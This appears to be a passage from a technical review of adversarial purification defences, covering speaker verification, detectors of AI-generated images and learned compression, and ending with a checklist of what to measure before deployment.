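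Speaker verification may hardly need denoising. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran AudioPure with and without its reverse steps and found nearly the same error rates on attacked speech. They then trained a network to predict helpful noise for each recording, which takes 0.014 seconds per second of speech. With this network, a denoiser is optional and mainly makes the result sound better.

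### Detectors of generated images

Some detectors of AI-generated images pass an image through a generative model and measure how much it changes, because generated images typically change less than real photographs. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors with perturbations of up to 8/255 and reduced their accuracy to almost zero. They then tried purification, adding noise at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the schedule and denoising with the generator that had made the fake images.

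In most settings accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give on a balanced set. It stayed that low even though the attack targeted only the detectors and was not designed to get past the purifier.

Purification removes the evidence these detectors need. On unattacked images, it lowered the three detectors' accuracy to 62.8%, 51.1% and 53.8%. The detectors rely on small differences between an image and its reconstruction, and a purifier replaces that kind of fine detail with the generator's own, so a purified photograph is partly a generated image. Changing the noise level is unlikely to solve this, because the defence has to replace fine detail that the detectors need intact.

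### Compression that invents detail

Learned image compression is a much faster way to purify an image. An encoder reduces the image to a short code, discarding detail, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. A decoder trained only for low error tends to blur the detail it cannot recover, as a one-step denoiser does. One trained for realism instead fills in plausible texture, such as leaves that were never in the photograph.

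In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared low and high realism using CRDR, a compression model with an adjustable realism setting. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, clean accuracy was 46.14% at low realism and 62.02% at high realism. After 400 PGD updates with a limit of 4/255, accuracy fell to 7.68% and 19.22%. Part of that gap comes from the higher clean accuracy at high realism, but the high-realism setting also kept 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism setting.

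So invented detail can help, at least when the classifier only has to name the object. This agrees with the earlier evidence that classifiers handle blur badly. Invented detail may not be safe for other tasks, since these experiments cover only object classes. Any plausible leaves will do for a tree, for example, but text can be misread if the denoiser invents a plausible letter that is wrong.

The protection is also modest. High-realism accuracy was 36.10% after ten updates and only slightly more than half that after 400. When Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven classifiers that were already robust, it lowered the accuracy of every one, with and without an attack. Testing with a single attack can be misleading. Hyperprior, another compression model, kept 78.84% accuracy when the attacker computed gradients directly through it, but 0.98% when the gradients came from a simpler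 network trained to imitate it.

CRDR processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion defence takes over an hour on the same type of graphics card. A defender could therefore test CRDR far more thoroughly.

### What to measure before deployment

1. Task accuracy on clean inputs. The test should use the real task at the real resolution, with the same voting rule as the finished system. DC-4's loss on text was 4.0 or 10.8 points depending on that rule alone. For systems that match faces or voices, a pass rate at one threshold can hide a gradual loss of similarity. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) instead measures how far apart the attacked and clean versions of a face remain after compression.
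2. Legibility of text. Running a text recogniser before and after purification and counting the changed characters shows the damage directly. The results should be split by letter height, and prices, dates and names deserve a separate count because one wrong character there matters most.
3. Delay per input. The time for one purified copy has to be multiplied by the number of copies in the vote. Run one after another, DC-4's 20 copies take about 28 seconds for a text photograph, while the four copies used for a shop page take about 4 seconds. AudioPure's three steps bring the time for a one-second clip from 0.1 to 1.0 seconds, which is already too slow for live speech on that hardware.
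4. Errors on rare classes. Because of the diffusion model's bias towards common images, a purifier may redraw an unusual product as a familiar one. An average will not reveal this. If a class makes up 0.5% of the inputs and its accuracy falls from 90% to zero, overall accuracy drops by only 0.45 points. The test set needs extra examples of such classes, with accuracy reported for each, and a record of which classes the purified images turn into.
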